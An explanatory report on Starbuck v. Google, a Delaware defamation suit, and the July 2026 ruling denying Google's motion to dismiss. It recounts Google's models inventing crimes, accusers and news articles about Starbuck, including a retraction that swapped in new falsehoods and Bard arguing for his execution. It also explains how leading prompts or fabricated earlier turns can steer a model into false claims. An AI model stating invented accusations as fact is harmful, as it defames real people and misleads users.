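# Google's motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's AI defamation lawsuit

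## What is the case about, and what was the court asked to decide?

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* is a defamation lawsuit in the Superior Court of Delaware. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google on 22 October 2025 over false accusations of crimes and misconduct that its artificial intelligence (AI) models had produced about him. On 17 November, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit at the start. Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026, and the case went on to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. She did not rule on whether Google is liable. She took Starbuck's factual allegations as true only for the purposes of the motion, and said she did not mean to convey agreement with them (Adams, 2026).

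### The parties and the products

Starbuck lives in Tennessee and describes himself as a filmmaker, journalist and activist. He became known for campaigning against corporate diversity, equity and inclusion programs. His targets have included Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The Google case is his second suit of this kind. He sued Meta over its chatbot in April 2025 and settled in August, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. The Meta case appears to have involved a different model and largely different falsehoods, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

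Google has its headquarters in California but is incorporated in Delaware, so Starbuck, a Tennessee resident, could sue it there. Plaintiffs in politically charged defamation cases have often chosen Delaware in recent years. Claims Journal mentions California Governor Gavin Newsom's $787 million suit against Fox News and French President Emmanuel Macron's suit against the podcaster Candace Owens. The venue turned out to matter a good deal for Starbuck because Delaware judges apply a lenient test to complaints.

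The case involves three Google products. Bard, the company's first public chatbot, opened for early access on 21 March 2023. Gemini is a model family that Google announced on 6 December 2023. On 8 February 2024, Google combined Bard with Gemini and dropped the Bard name. Gemma is a family of models that Google releases openly for developers to download and build on. In the complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Starbuck's lawyers (Baughman, Deol, Franklin-Murdock and colleagues, 2025) call Gemma a chatbot and one of several tools "powered by Gemini". Adams called all of the products together "Google AI".

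Starbuck seeks damages for 22 statements (the 22 outputs) dated 14 August to 17 October 2025, at least eighteen months after Google retired the Bard name. He attributes most of the earlier ones, through 21 August, to Gemma and most of the later ones to Gemini. Claims Journal wrongly described the ruling as one about Bard's output. When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said that most of the allegations related to Bard and that the company had dealt with them in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The complaint does spend several pages on Bard's statements, but as background to Starbuck's argument that Google had known of the problem for a long time.

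All three products run on large language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Given a prompt, which consists of the user's text and the earlier turns of the conversation, the model computes a likely next fragment of text, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. This basic procedure doesn't check the answer against a record of facts, although developers can add a search step that helps. False sentences therefore read as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and it may include a name, a date and a link to a newspaper article that nobody wrote. The Google spokesperson called hallucinations "a well-known issue for all LLMs" and said the company discloses the issue and works to minimize it.

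### What a plaintiff must show

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation. In Delaware, as Adams sets out the law, a plaintiff has to allege facts supporting five elements:

1. The statement has a defamatory character.
2. The defendant published it to a third party.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
4. The third party understood its defamatory character.
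5. The plaintiff suffered injury.

In defamation law, "publishing" a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. A private letter can therefore count, but a chatbot's answer that only Starbuck read would not.

Google argued that the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, should govern instead of Delaware's. Tennessee law focuses on fault, requiring that the defendant published the statement knowing that it was false and defaming, with reckless disregard for its truth, or after negligently failing to find out whether it was true. The practical difference between the two states' laws was in damages. Starbuck sued for defamation per se, a Delaware doctrine under which plaintiffs need not prove special damages (specific financial losses) for certain categories of statement. Tennessee has no such doctrine. Adams did not have to choose between the two states'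 laws because she found the complaint sufficient under either.

Public figures who sue for defamation carry an extra burden in every state, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, an elected city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 from the newspaper over an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters. The justices overturned the award. They held that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They worried that people who must guarantee every factual assertion would censor even true statements, because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of trying.

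Later decisions extended the actual malice rule from officials to public figures generally, and both sides accept, for this motion, that Starbuck is one. Despite its name, the rule does not require a plaintiff to show spite. It concerns what the defendant knew or suspected about the truth of the statement. Starbuck therefore cannot win by showing only that Google was careless, though that could be enough for a private person suing under the Tennessee formula.

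### How little a complaint has to show in Delaware

Google filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end a lawsuit at the start because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. The judge does not hear witnesses or weigh evidence. A Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, credits even vague allegations if they give the other side notice of the claim, and draws all reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. The judge does not accept unreasonable inferences or conclusions with no specific facts behind them. If recovery is "reasonably conceivable" under these rules, the judge denies the motion.

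The leading authority is a mortgage dispute, *Central Mortgage Company v. Morgan Stanley Mortgage Capital Holdings LLC* (Steele, 2011), in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived a loan servicer's suit. A lower judge had dismissed the servicer's main claims on the ground that it never gave Morgan Stanley proper notice of the defects in its loans. Writing for the Supreme Court, Steele held that the servicer's allegation that it had given notice was enough at this stage, and that whether the notice was adequate was a factual question for later. The plaintiff might find its claims impossible to prove, he wrote, "but that is not the test to survive a motion to dismiss."

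Steele also set Delaware's test apart from the stricter one that federal courts use, and both are far below what Starbuck would have to meet at trial on actual malice:

| Threshold | Where and when it applies | What the plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable conceivability | Delaware courts, motion to dismiss | Allegations on which success is possible |
| Plausibility | Federal courts, motion to dismiss | Allegations that support a reasonable inference of liability: more than possible, less than probable |
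| Clear and convincing evidence | Trial, for actual malice | Evidence that makes actual malice highly probable |

The first two differ more than their wording suggests. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), federal judges may draw on "judicial experience and common sense" in deciding whether a claim is plausible. Some of Starbuck's most important allegations rest on a chatbot's statements to a user about its own makers. A federal judge could have considered how believable those statements are, but Adams had to ask only whether they might be true. Tennessee's highest court also declined to adopt the federal test, in 2011, but the summary of a talk on the case by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026), recorded six days after the ruling, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

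The last row of the table concerns proof, which Google's lawyers conflated with the first row. They wrote more than once that Starbuck had to "plead" actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams said this was incorrect. A plaintiff has to produce that evidence after discovery, and Delaware's procedural rules allow a complaint to allege malice in general terms. Getting past the first threshold is therefore very weak evidence that Starbuck would get past the third.

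### The ShotSpotter argument

Google's more serious argument for a tougher test was that a defamation complaint must meet a higher standard than other complaints. It cited two earlier decisions of the same Delaware court, *ShotSpotter v. VICE Media* (2022) and *Armenta v. G/O Media* (2024). The reasoning is that even a weak defamation suit can discourage speech, because other speakers see that they could have to pay for years of litigation before winning.

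Adams answered by tracing the citations in a long footnote. The judge in *Armenta* had relied on *ShotSpotter*, and the judge in *ShotSpotter* had relied on two federal decisions from Washington, D.C. In one, *Kahl v. Bureau of National Affairs* (2017), the appeals court wrote that the Supreme Court had directed judges to "expeditiously weed out unmeritorious defamation suits". But *Kahl* was an appeal about summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial, after discovery, when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that matters. For its remark, the court cited another summary judgment case and *Sullivan*, which reached the Supreme Court after a jury verdict. The other decision, *Fairbanks v. Roller* (2018), did concern a motion to dismiss, but the court relied on *Kahl* and was subject to the stricter federal pleading rules. The *ShotSpotter* opinion itself restated Delaware's low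 standard. Adams concluded that she knew of no Delaware case "definitively heightening" the test for defamation, and she applied the ordinary one.

This is hard to fault as a reading of precedent, but the policy argument has some support in *Sullivan*, where the justices named the expense of a defense as one thing that silences critics. Adams acknowledged that earlier judges had seen benefits in dismissing defamation suits early. But a trial judge could not turn that preference into a new rule, because Steele had written that conceivability remains the standard until the Delaware Supreme Court decides otherwise or the civil rules change. Google could still make the argument to a higher court.

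### The motion and its three grounds

Starbuck's complaint of 22 October 2025 contains one count, defamation per se. He asks for a jury trial, compensatory damages that his lawyers estimate at more than $15 million, and punitive damages. He also wants a permanent order to stop Google's AI from repeating any statement the court finds defamatory, though his lawyers concede that the Superior Court cannot issue one without further procedural steps.

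Google filed its motion and opening brief on 17 November. Starbuck answered on 22 December, and Google replied on 19 January 2026. Adams heard oral argument on 3 March, received the transcript on 6 April, and ruled on 24 July. In September, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discussed the suit's theory of actual malice.

Google argued that Starbuck had failed to allege facts showing that anyone else received the 22 outputs (publication), that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered the damages Tennessee law requires. Alongside these grounds, it accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate, as Brittain reported on the day of the filing. Google's brief put damages first, but Adams considered that ground last because Google's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that she would not need to decide it if the claim failed on the other two.

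In its motion, Google did not contend that the 22 outputs were true, and it assumed for the time being that an AI model's output can be defamatory. Adams therefore took no position on whether a defamation claim over AI output is viable, an area of law she called "murky waters."

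## What does Starbuck say Google's AI told people about him?

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Starbuck describes two episodes in which Google's AI produced statements about him. The first involved Bard in December 2023, and the second involved Gemma and Gemini between August and October 2025. He seeks damages only for the second. No court has yet tested his account. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but it disputes how they came about and whether Starbuck has shown that anyone else received them.

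### Bard in 2023

Starbuck alleges he learned in December 2023 that Bard was linking him to Richard Spencer, a prominent white nationalist. He says Bard generated claims that he had called Spencer a "brilliant intellectual", attended events Spencer hosted, and later distanced himself from Spencer to improve his own image. Starbuck denies ever supporting Spencer or making a public statement about him.

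When Starbuck asked for sources, Bard returned a list of links, including articles from the *New York Times*, the Daily Beast and the Southern Poverty Law Center (an organization that tracks extremist groups), as well as videos, social media posts and two books. He says none of this material exists. Some of the links were dead, and others led to websites that didn't contain what Bard had described.

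Bard also generated "[a]rguments for the death penalty for Robby Starbuck", including that executing him would stop his "hateful words and actions" from doing more harm. In the complaint, Starbuck's lawyers present these arguments as a product of Bard's false picture of him and omit the question that led to them. Hernandez reported in *Google's AI program lies about Robby Starbuck, argues he should be killed*, an article for the partisan site The Post Millennial, that Starbuck had asked Bard whether "Robby Starbuck should be put to death", and placed that question before the claims about Spencer. Hernandez's chronology is not entirely reliable, since the article says Google released Bard only a week earlier, when early access had begun in March. Still, the output looks less spontaneous with the prompt included than it does in the complaint.

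Starbuck compares this answer with Bard's refusal to argue that the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "should be put to death for offending people". He sees the difference as a sign of political animus in Google's algorithm. Hernandez adds that Bard answered no when asked whether the congresswoman Ilhan Omar should lose custody of her children. A few exchanges are weak evidence of a political pattern, because a language model's answers can change with small differences in wording and even when the same prompt is repeated.

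Starbuck offers the Spencer claims and the arguments for execution only as evidence that Google had notice of the problem, and he is not suing over them. Some press reports confuse the two sets of statements. ABA Journal listed the Spencer link first among the false claims that had defamed Starbuck, and PPC Land (2025), a trade site for online marketers, attributed the sexual assault allegations to Bard as well. An AI-generated summary of the July 2026 ruling, OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), repeats that mistake.

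### The 22 outputs

Starbuck's lawyers list the 22 outputs by date, but the list does not show which model produced each one. The narrative part of the complaint attributes 14 of the outputs to Gemma and 6 to Gemini. Of the other two, it attributes the 17 October output only to "Google AI" and has no entry for 20 August, the date of an output about the Capitol riot.

| Main accusation | Gemma | Gemini | Neither named | Total |
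|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Stalking or a criminal record | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Taking part in the riot of 6 January 2021 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A shooting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other abuse, or false claims of military service | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 |

Fifteen of the 22 statements date from 14 to 21 August 2025. Starbuck says Gemma produced five of them on 14 August alone: that multiple women had accused him of sexual assault and harassment, that at least eight women had come forward, that he had been accused of raping a minor, that a former nanny had accused him of abuse and neglect, and that he had falsely claimed to have served in the military.

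The accusations of sexual misconduct have very different settings. One of Gemma's is set in a church-style youth group in the early 2000s, and others are set in the adult film industry, where Starbuck says he has never worked. Gemini's accusations include a rape after a concert in Nashville in 2010 and harassment in the music industry. In another of Gemini's accounts, three women, one of them a minor, came forward with accusations during his 2022 campaign for Congress.

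The supposed criminal record also varied. Gemma's outputs mention several restraining orders and a conviction for violating one. On 19 August, it generated a statement that Starbuck's "confirmed criminal record" and the allegations of grooming and assault made him an "unacceptable level of risk" to children. In October, Gemini generated a different record, with a 2001 assault conviction and charges involving drugs and disorderly conduct. Starbuck says he has no criminal record.

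According to Starbuck, the models' answers cited photographs, a viral video and cell phone tracking data linking him to the riot at the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says none of this evidence exists and that he was in Tennessee that day. Gemini's answers also described a livestream from the area and his cooperation with the FBI.

According to the last and most specific of the 22 outputs, Starbuck shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun over a parking space in Nashville on 16 February 2002, when he was 23, and later pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. His age alone makes this hard to believe. In Dhillon Law Group's press release *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google* (2025), he says he was two years old in 1991, so he would have been about twelve or thirteen at the time.

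Many of the outputs quoted in the complaint report accusations against Starbuck without asserting that they are true. He responds that nobody had ever made such accusations. But his lawyers' list of statements is sometimes blunter than the outputs it summarizes. For 21 August, they list a statement that he was "inside the Capitol building", but the quoted output describes an image in which he appears to be in a doorway, and adds that he denies having gone in. For 1 October, they list a statement that he "engaged in multiple instances of sexual assault", but Gemini's quoted text reports what several women had alleged. The full transcripts could matter a good deal, because a jury would have to judge the models' words rather than the lawyers' summary.

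Some of the most lurid claims in the complaint are not among the 22 that Starbuck lists as grounds for damages. Gemma generated a statement that he was named in the flight logs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's private jet, and another that he was a person of interest in the Fulton County, Georgia, investigation into attempts to overturn the 2020 election. He denies both. Brittain's *Conservative activist sues Google over AI-generated statements* mentions the Epstein claim alongside others that are on the list. The Dhillon Law Group press release has a fabricated murder accusation in its headline, although the complaint mentions "possible implication in a murder" only in passing.

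### Invented articles and invented accusers

Google's AI cited sources for the false claims. In one example from the complaint, it credited the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Sarah Nassauer with an article of 29 November 2023 headlined "Robbie Starbuck, a Rising Star in Conservative Media, Faces Allegations of Sexual Misconduct". Starbuck says no such article exists, and the headline misspells his first name. He lists ten more journalists, including Maggie Haberman of the *New York Times*, whom the AI falsely described as having reported on the allegations. The AI also named six television shows and podcasts, including *Morning Joe* and *The Joe Rogan Experience*.

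Starbuck says that in August, Gemma cited a nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article as evidence that he had committed sexual harassment, punched a woman and given her a black eye, been at the Capitol during the riot, and engaged in misconduct in the adult film industry. In October, Gemini cited a *Rolling Stone* article for another alleged assault. Many of the links were dead, and one led only to Mediaite's general news page. Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* quotes Starbuck's complaint about a nonexistent Mediaite article on the Epstein flight logs. At least one cited document, the congressional committee's report on the Capitol riot, is real, but Starbuck says it doesn't mention him.

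Starbuck alleges that the accusers are also invented. He has married once and is still married, yet Gemma's output mentioned an ex-wife called Heather on 15 August and one called Amanda on 19 August. A woman named Jessica appears in outputs from five dates, with different surnames or none and a different story almost every time. This inconsistency is roughly what one would expect from a program that assembles likely-sounding text. It fits less well with someone at Google having planted a particular story about Starbuck, though it doesn't rule out a more general bias.

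When a user pressed Gemma on 14 August, it produced a retraction that included the words "I fabricated that information", but the same answer replaced the sexual abuse claims with new ones about "workplace mistreatment" and exploitative labor practices. Later outputs repeated the sexual allegations with new citations. Starbuck alleges that other companies' chatbots, when asked about the same accusations, identified them as false and refused to repeat them. Gemini also generated statements about its own political bias and about how many users had received the falsehoods. Starbuck treats these statements as admissions by Google.

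### The warnings to Google

Starbuck first complained on 13 December 2023, in posts on X that tagged Google, its AI division, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist for AI, Jeff Dean. He asked the company to retract and correct Bard's statements. "Imagine a future where Bard is used to decide whether you get a loan", he wrote, as quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Activist Robby Starbuck Sues Google Over Claims of False AI Info* (2025).

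The same day, a Google employee named Carla Sonnenberg contacted him. She said she had been an early tester of Bard and knew two engineers who worked on it. At her request, he emailed her the details. On 22 February 2024 he posted again, this time also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director at Bard, and asked whether Google would apologize publicly. Krawczyk then began following him on X. Two days later Sonnenberg emailed him: "Sorry I couldn't help you with this, Robby. I tried." She added that she had resigned the day before but, in the email as quoted, gave no reason.

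Starbuck's lawyers refer to "direct emails with Google engineers" in the introduction to the complaint, but the only emails they describe are with Sonnenberg, whom they call an employee and early tester, not an engineer. They also cite no dated warning from the next seventeen months. Adams found it unclear what false information, if any, Google's AI had produced about Starbuck during that time.

His lawyers then sent Google two legal notices, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. They served correspondence on the company's registered agent, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving it. The first of the 22 outputs came two days after the second notice. The Wall Street Journal saw cease-and-desist letters from that summer, but neither side gave the notices to the court, and Adams did not know which false statements they identified.

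The notices cannot have quoted any of the 22 outputs, which came later, but they may have described earlier answers with the same accusations. Starbuck said his breaking point was the claim about child rape, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck on why he sued Google*. The notices may not have mentioned that claim, because the earliest example in the complaint is from 14 August and Google's AI may not have made it before then.

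The two sides also disagree about what Google did next. Starbuck alleges that it "sat back and did nothing". One of his lawyers, Krista Baughman, told The Wall Street Journal that further letters seemed futile because Google was not engaging as the matter required. Her criticism is milder and allows that Google may have responded in some way. Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, said the company "did try to work with the complainant's lawyers to address their concerns", PPC Land reported.

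### What Starbuck wants from the court

Starbuck seeks compensation estimated at more than $15 million, and he would have to prove the amount at trial. He also seeks punitive damages to deter Google from publishing false content about individuals, as well as his legal costs.

Starbuck wants a permanent injunction, which Delaware's Superior Court cannot ordinarily grant. In a footnote to the complaint, his lawyers propose two ways to get one if they first prove at trial that the statements are false. The case could move to the Court of Chancery, which handles injunctions, or the Superior Court judge could be temporarily appointed as a vice chancellor, a Chancery judge.

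The Dhillon Law Group press release describes a broader order, under which Google would have to remove the false statements and build safeguards against future defamation. The request in the complaint covers only the repetition of statements already judged defamatory. Even that narrower order may be hard to carry out. Google can't simply delete a page, because a language model generates each answer anew and can word the same accusation in many ways.

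### Google's first reply

Google responded on 22 October 2025, the day Starbuck sued. Castañeda said, "Most of these claims relate to hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", as quoted in *Google hit with lawsuit over AI 'hallucinations'* (Penley, 2025).

This is wrong about the 22 outputs, which all date from August to October 2025. Starbuck attributes none of them to Bard. It also doesn't fit the complaint as a whole, which describes Bard's outputs in eight paragraphs and the 2025 outputs in about forty. Castañeda may not have seen the complaint yet, since he told The Wall Street Journal that Google would review it "when we receive it". PPC Land nevertheless inferred from his reply that the defamatory content had come from an earlier generation of Google's AI.

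The narrower claim, that Google dealt with Bard's hallucinations in 2023, could still be true. If Google acted in response to Starbuck's first posts, it had less than three weeks to do so before the year ended. He alleges that Bard kept producing similar falsehoods, but he gives no dated example from 2024.

Google made a better point when it told Fox Business that Gemma is a model for developers to build on, "fundamentally different" from the Gemini app that consumers use. That is relevant to 14 of the 22 outputs, but not to the six that Starbuck attributes to Gemini. Google also said it could not reproduce the results in its consumer products. This is weak evidence that they never occurred, because answers vary between attempts and change as new information becomes available. The day after Starbuck sued, Fox journalists asked Gemini whether anyone had accused him of crimes. Gemini answered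 that he had been accused, but that the accusations were "primarily reported as false claims generated by Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems".

Castañeda also argued that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading." According to Penley, Starbuck replied on Fox News that his prompts were as simple as "Hey, tell me about Robby Starbuck". The complaint contains only a few of them. One, from 21 August, was a direct question about whether he had been accused of sexual assault, and Gemma answered with the story about the youth group. Google said it needed to see the prompts.

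## Did Starbuck provoke the false statements, and would it matter?

In its motion, Google attributed the false statements to Starbuck's "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" (Dataconomy, *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case*, 2025). Google also objected that his complaint leaves out the exact prompts. If Starbuck steered the models into accusing him and then quoted only their replies, the quotations are poor evidence of what anyone else would have seen.

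Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, called the argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming" in a statement to Brittain. She said Google had published "life-altering lies" about an innocent person and then blamed him for them. Transcripts could settle whether Google's account is false, as she claims. The complaint quotes many of the answers at length, so Starbuck or his lawyers presumably have at least some of the full exchanges.

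"Misuse" is also ambiguous. It could mean asking ordinary questions of a tool Google built for programmers, or wording questions to get a false answer. Google has publicly made both accusations, and the evidence for the first is much better.

### What the complaint reveals about the prompts

Starbuck's complaint quotes dozens of passages from the 2025 outputs but only one of the prompts, and even there his lawyers substituted "[Mr. Starbuck]" for the words the user typed. It describes five others clearly enough to show what the user wanted to know:

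| Date (2025) | Model | What the user asked | What the model generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Gemma | How many victims Starbuck has | At least eight women had come forward |
| 15 August | Gemma | For more about a *Rolling Stone* article | He had punched a woman and thrown a lamp at her |
| 19 August | Gemma | Whether he was in the Epstein files | His name was in the flight logs |
| 21 August | Gemma | "Has [Mr. Starbuck] been accused of sexual assault" | A woman said he had abused her as a teenager |
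| 1 October | Gemini | For more about other women's allegations | Accounts from four named women and two others |
| 9 October | Gemini | How old the alleged victims were | One was a minor |

The Epstein question and the question of 21 August raise ugly subjects, but "no" would have been a natural answer to either. The other four questions presuppose an accusation, but according to the complaint, each came after the model had already generated such an accusation. Someone who has just read that several women accused a man of assault might well ask how many victims there were, and asking that isn't manipulation.

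The complaint doesn't show how these conversations began. It quotes Gemma's first accusation of 14 August without the prompt that produced it. The user may have typed "Tell me about Robby Starbuck" or "List the women who accused Robby Starbuck", and the quoted answer would fit either. There is some reason not to assume the prompt was neutral, since the same lawyers left out the question that produced Bard's arguments for executing Starbuck.

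The nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article raises a similar doubt. It appears in Gemma's outputs on 14, 15 and 21 August and in one of Gemini's on 1 October. Language models don't ordinarily carry text from one conversation to another, so either the models generated the same magazine's name independently or users typed the article's name into new chats. The first is quite possible, because *Rolling Stone* is a plausible source for such stories and the article's supposed contents kept changing. But a user who asks in a new chat what the *Rolling Stone* article reported has supplied the false premise, even if an earlier chat produced it.

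### What Gemma is for

Google releases Gemma's weights, the numbers set during training, so that developers can adapt the model and run it on their own machines. Google Cloud's *Use Gemma open models* describes Gemma as a set of models based on Gemini that the "AI development community" can extend. The complaint's phrase "powered by Gemini" is imprecise because Gemma is a separate, lighter model built from related technology.

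Developers can also use Gemma without downloading it, through an application programming interface (API) that lets their programs send text to the model and receive an answer. Until the end of October 2025, they could also use it in AI Studio, Google's website for building AI-powered apps. Users of AI Studio choose a model, type a prompt and read the reply, so it can look much like a consumer chatbot. They have to attest that they are developers, according to Google's post in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. In the complaint, Starbuck calls Gemma a chatbot and does not say how anyone accessed it.

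In the Gemini app, Google controls the model's standing instructions, access to web search and safety filters. In a developer tool, users can write the standing instructions themselves and adjust how random the wording is. Through an API, a developer can also submit an invented conversation in which the model appears to have already made a claim. With that much control, a determined user can get a model to produce almost any sentence. Neither the complaint nor the ruling mentions Starbuck using such methods.

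Google's argument about developer tools fits the 14 outputs that Starbuck attributes to Gemma better than the six he attributes to Gemini. It might also cover those six, because AI Studio offers Gemini models too, and "Gemini" in the complaint could mean the model or the app. Google would need to show which one the user used.

Google's documentation partly supports the claim that Gemma is the wrong tool for looking people up. Google's *gemma-3-270m*, the description that accompanies the Gemma 3 models, warns that they "are not knowledge bases" and may generate incorrect statements. Gemma works far better inside a product that supplies the facts than as a source of facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 10.0% and the smallest one tested scored 2.2%. The largest scored 74.9% on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answer sticks to a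 document it has been given.

But the same document lists "question answering" among the tasks the models are well suited to. It also gives chatbots and helping researchers by "answering questions about specific topics" as intended uses. Google can fairly respond that it expected developers to add safeguards before the public saw the answers, but it would have a harder time arguing that asking a factual question is itself misuse.

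### Blackburn's complaint and the withdrawal

A week after Starbuck sued, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised his case with Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, at a Senate hearing. In a letter to Google's chief executive the next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemma had falsely claimed both that Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Erickson had replied at the hearing that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them."

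Her letter also described a new example, in which Gemma answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with a story about a state trooper and non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation or person existed and that her campaign was in 1998. The links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated articles.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio that Friday, 31 October, but kept it available through the API. In a post on X, the company said non-developers had been trying to use the AI Studio version to answer factual questions, according to a TechCrunch article that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reprinted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Google also said it had not meant the model "for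 factual assistance or for consumers to use".

This explanation does not fit well with the motion Google filed seventeen days later. The post on X describes people asking Gemma factual questions and does not suggest that they tricked it. It also shows that Google knew the public was using Gemma this way, which makes it more plausible that someone besides Starbuck received a false biography of him.

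In a second letter, dated 19 November, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemini made no accusation when asked the same question about her. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. One question is weak evidence, but if the result is typical, it helps Google by supporting its distinction between a developer model and its flagship product, and helps Starbuck by weakening any suggestion that false accusations are unavoidable in language models. It doesn't explain the six outputs that Starbuck attributes to Gemini.

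Blackburn also objected that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the copies developers had already built into their own applications. The removal wasn't permanent. Google released a new generation, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), about a month after Adams heard argument on whether to dismiss Starbuck's suit. In its announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google invited readers to "Start experimenting in seconds" and offered the two largest versions in AI Studio.

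### How a question becomes an accusation

The complaint describes a hypothetical ordinary user who types "Who is Robby Starbuck?" but includes no answer to that question. Plenty of real text describes Starbuck as a filmmaker, an activist and a former candidate for Congress, so the model would likely describe him in similar terms. It may get details wrong, but nothing in the question suggests a crime.

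The question "How many victims does he have?" is different because it presupposes that he has victims. Such questions appear mostly in writing about real offenders, where a number tends to follow. To answer correctly, the model has to reject the premise and state that nobody has accused him. Few texts contain an answer like that, because people rarely write that a particular man has never been accused of assault. A number is therefore a more likely continuation, and Gemma generated "[a]t least 8 women".

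Developers can train a model to decline in such cases, but the usual incentives discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), which PPC Land summarized when Starbuck sued, compares models to students taking an exam that rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training for a higher score favors guessing. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average minus 0.8 points, and declining would score better.

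Once Gemini gives a false answer, that answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one. The exchange of 9 October shows how this can lead to further false statements. Gemini first generated three anonymous accusers from Starbuck's 2022 campaign, Jane Does 1 through 3. The user then asked how old the alleged victims were, and Gemini said one was a minor. A short and fairly natural question about people Gemini had already invented thus led to one of the gravest accusations in the lawsuit, sexual assault of a minor.

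Something similar may have happened on 19 August, when Gemma called Starbuck an "unacceptable level of risk" to children because of his "confirmed criminal record". Gemma had falsely stated the same day that he had faced stalking charges and been convicted. If all of this happened in one chat, the model was relying on its own inventions as fact. The phrase also reads like an answer to a question about whether Starbuck was safe around children, but the complaint doesn't give the question.

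A user can exploit this process by asserting a crime in the first message and asking for more detail in each later one. Google's spokesperson was right that a creative person can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. But the two prompts whose wording is public, the one about Starbuck on 21 August and the one about Blackburn, ask nearly the same plain question, and each produced an accuser, a story and links to articles that did not exist. These examples show that a plain question could be enough to get false statements, but they don't show how often Gemma answered such questions correctly, because both come from people with a complaint against Google.

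### Publication, consent and other people's chats

If Starbuck did coax the models into some of the 22 outputs, as Google argues, the legal effect depends on who read them. If he typed the prompt and only he saw the answer, Google did not publish it in the sense defamation law requires. The claim over that output fails even if his prompt was neutral, so Google doesn't need to prove he coaxed the model.

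Provocation matters more if someone else also read the statements. Under section 583 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a person's consent to the publication of a defamatory statement is a complete defense. The standard example is a dismissed employee who insists that the boss explain the firing in front of a colleague. The employee needn't know exactly what the boss will say, but must have reason to know it may be defamatory.

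By the date of the first output, Starbuck had reason to expect false statements, because his lawyers had already sent Google two legal notices about earlier ones. If he then asked leading questions while a colleague watched the screen, Google could argue that he had invited the false answers.

Section 584 limits this defense. A person who honestly asks whether a defamatory statement exists, where it came from or what it contains can still sue when the speaker repeats it. Starbuck could say he was making this kind of inquiry, since the only practical way to find out what a chatbot tells people is to ask it. The transcripts would matter a great deal, because neutral questions would look like an investigation, while prompts that pressed for worse and worse crimes would look like an attempt to create grounds for a lawsuit.

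The complaint says that a "third party" submitted the queries of 15 August, but it doesn't identify the person. A curious stranger would be a useful witness for Starbuck, but if the person was a friend or employee testing Gemma at his request, Google could argue that he had consented through them.

Starbuck's consent would not cover what Google's AI generated for people who had nothing to do with him. According to the complaint, a member of a mothers' group looked him up and got a biography that mentioned assault allegations. If that happened, he had no part in the exchange, and nothing he typed in August would excuse it. On the day of the filing, Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that there could be a basis for liability where the outputs reached people who might have been deceived, as opposed to people who already knew about the hallucinations and were investigating them further.

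A stranger's own prompt could still make a difference. Someone who asks whether Starbuck has a criminal record has reason to take the answer as fact, unlike someone who asks for a short story in which he shoots a man.

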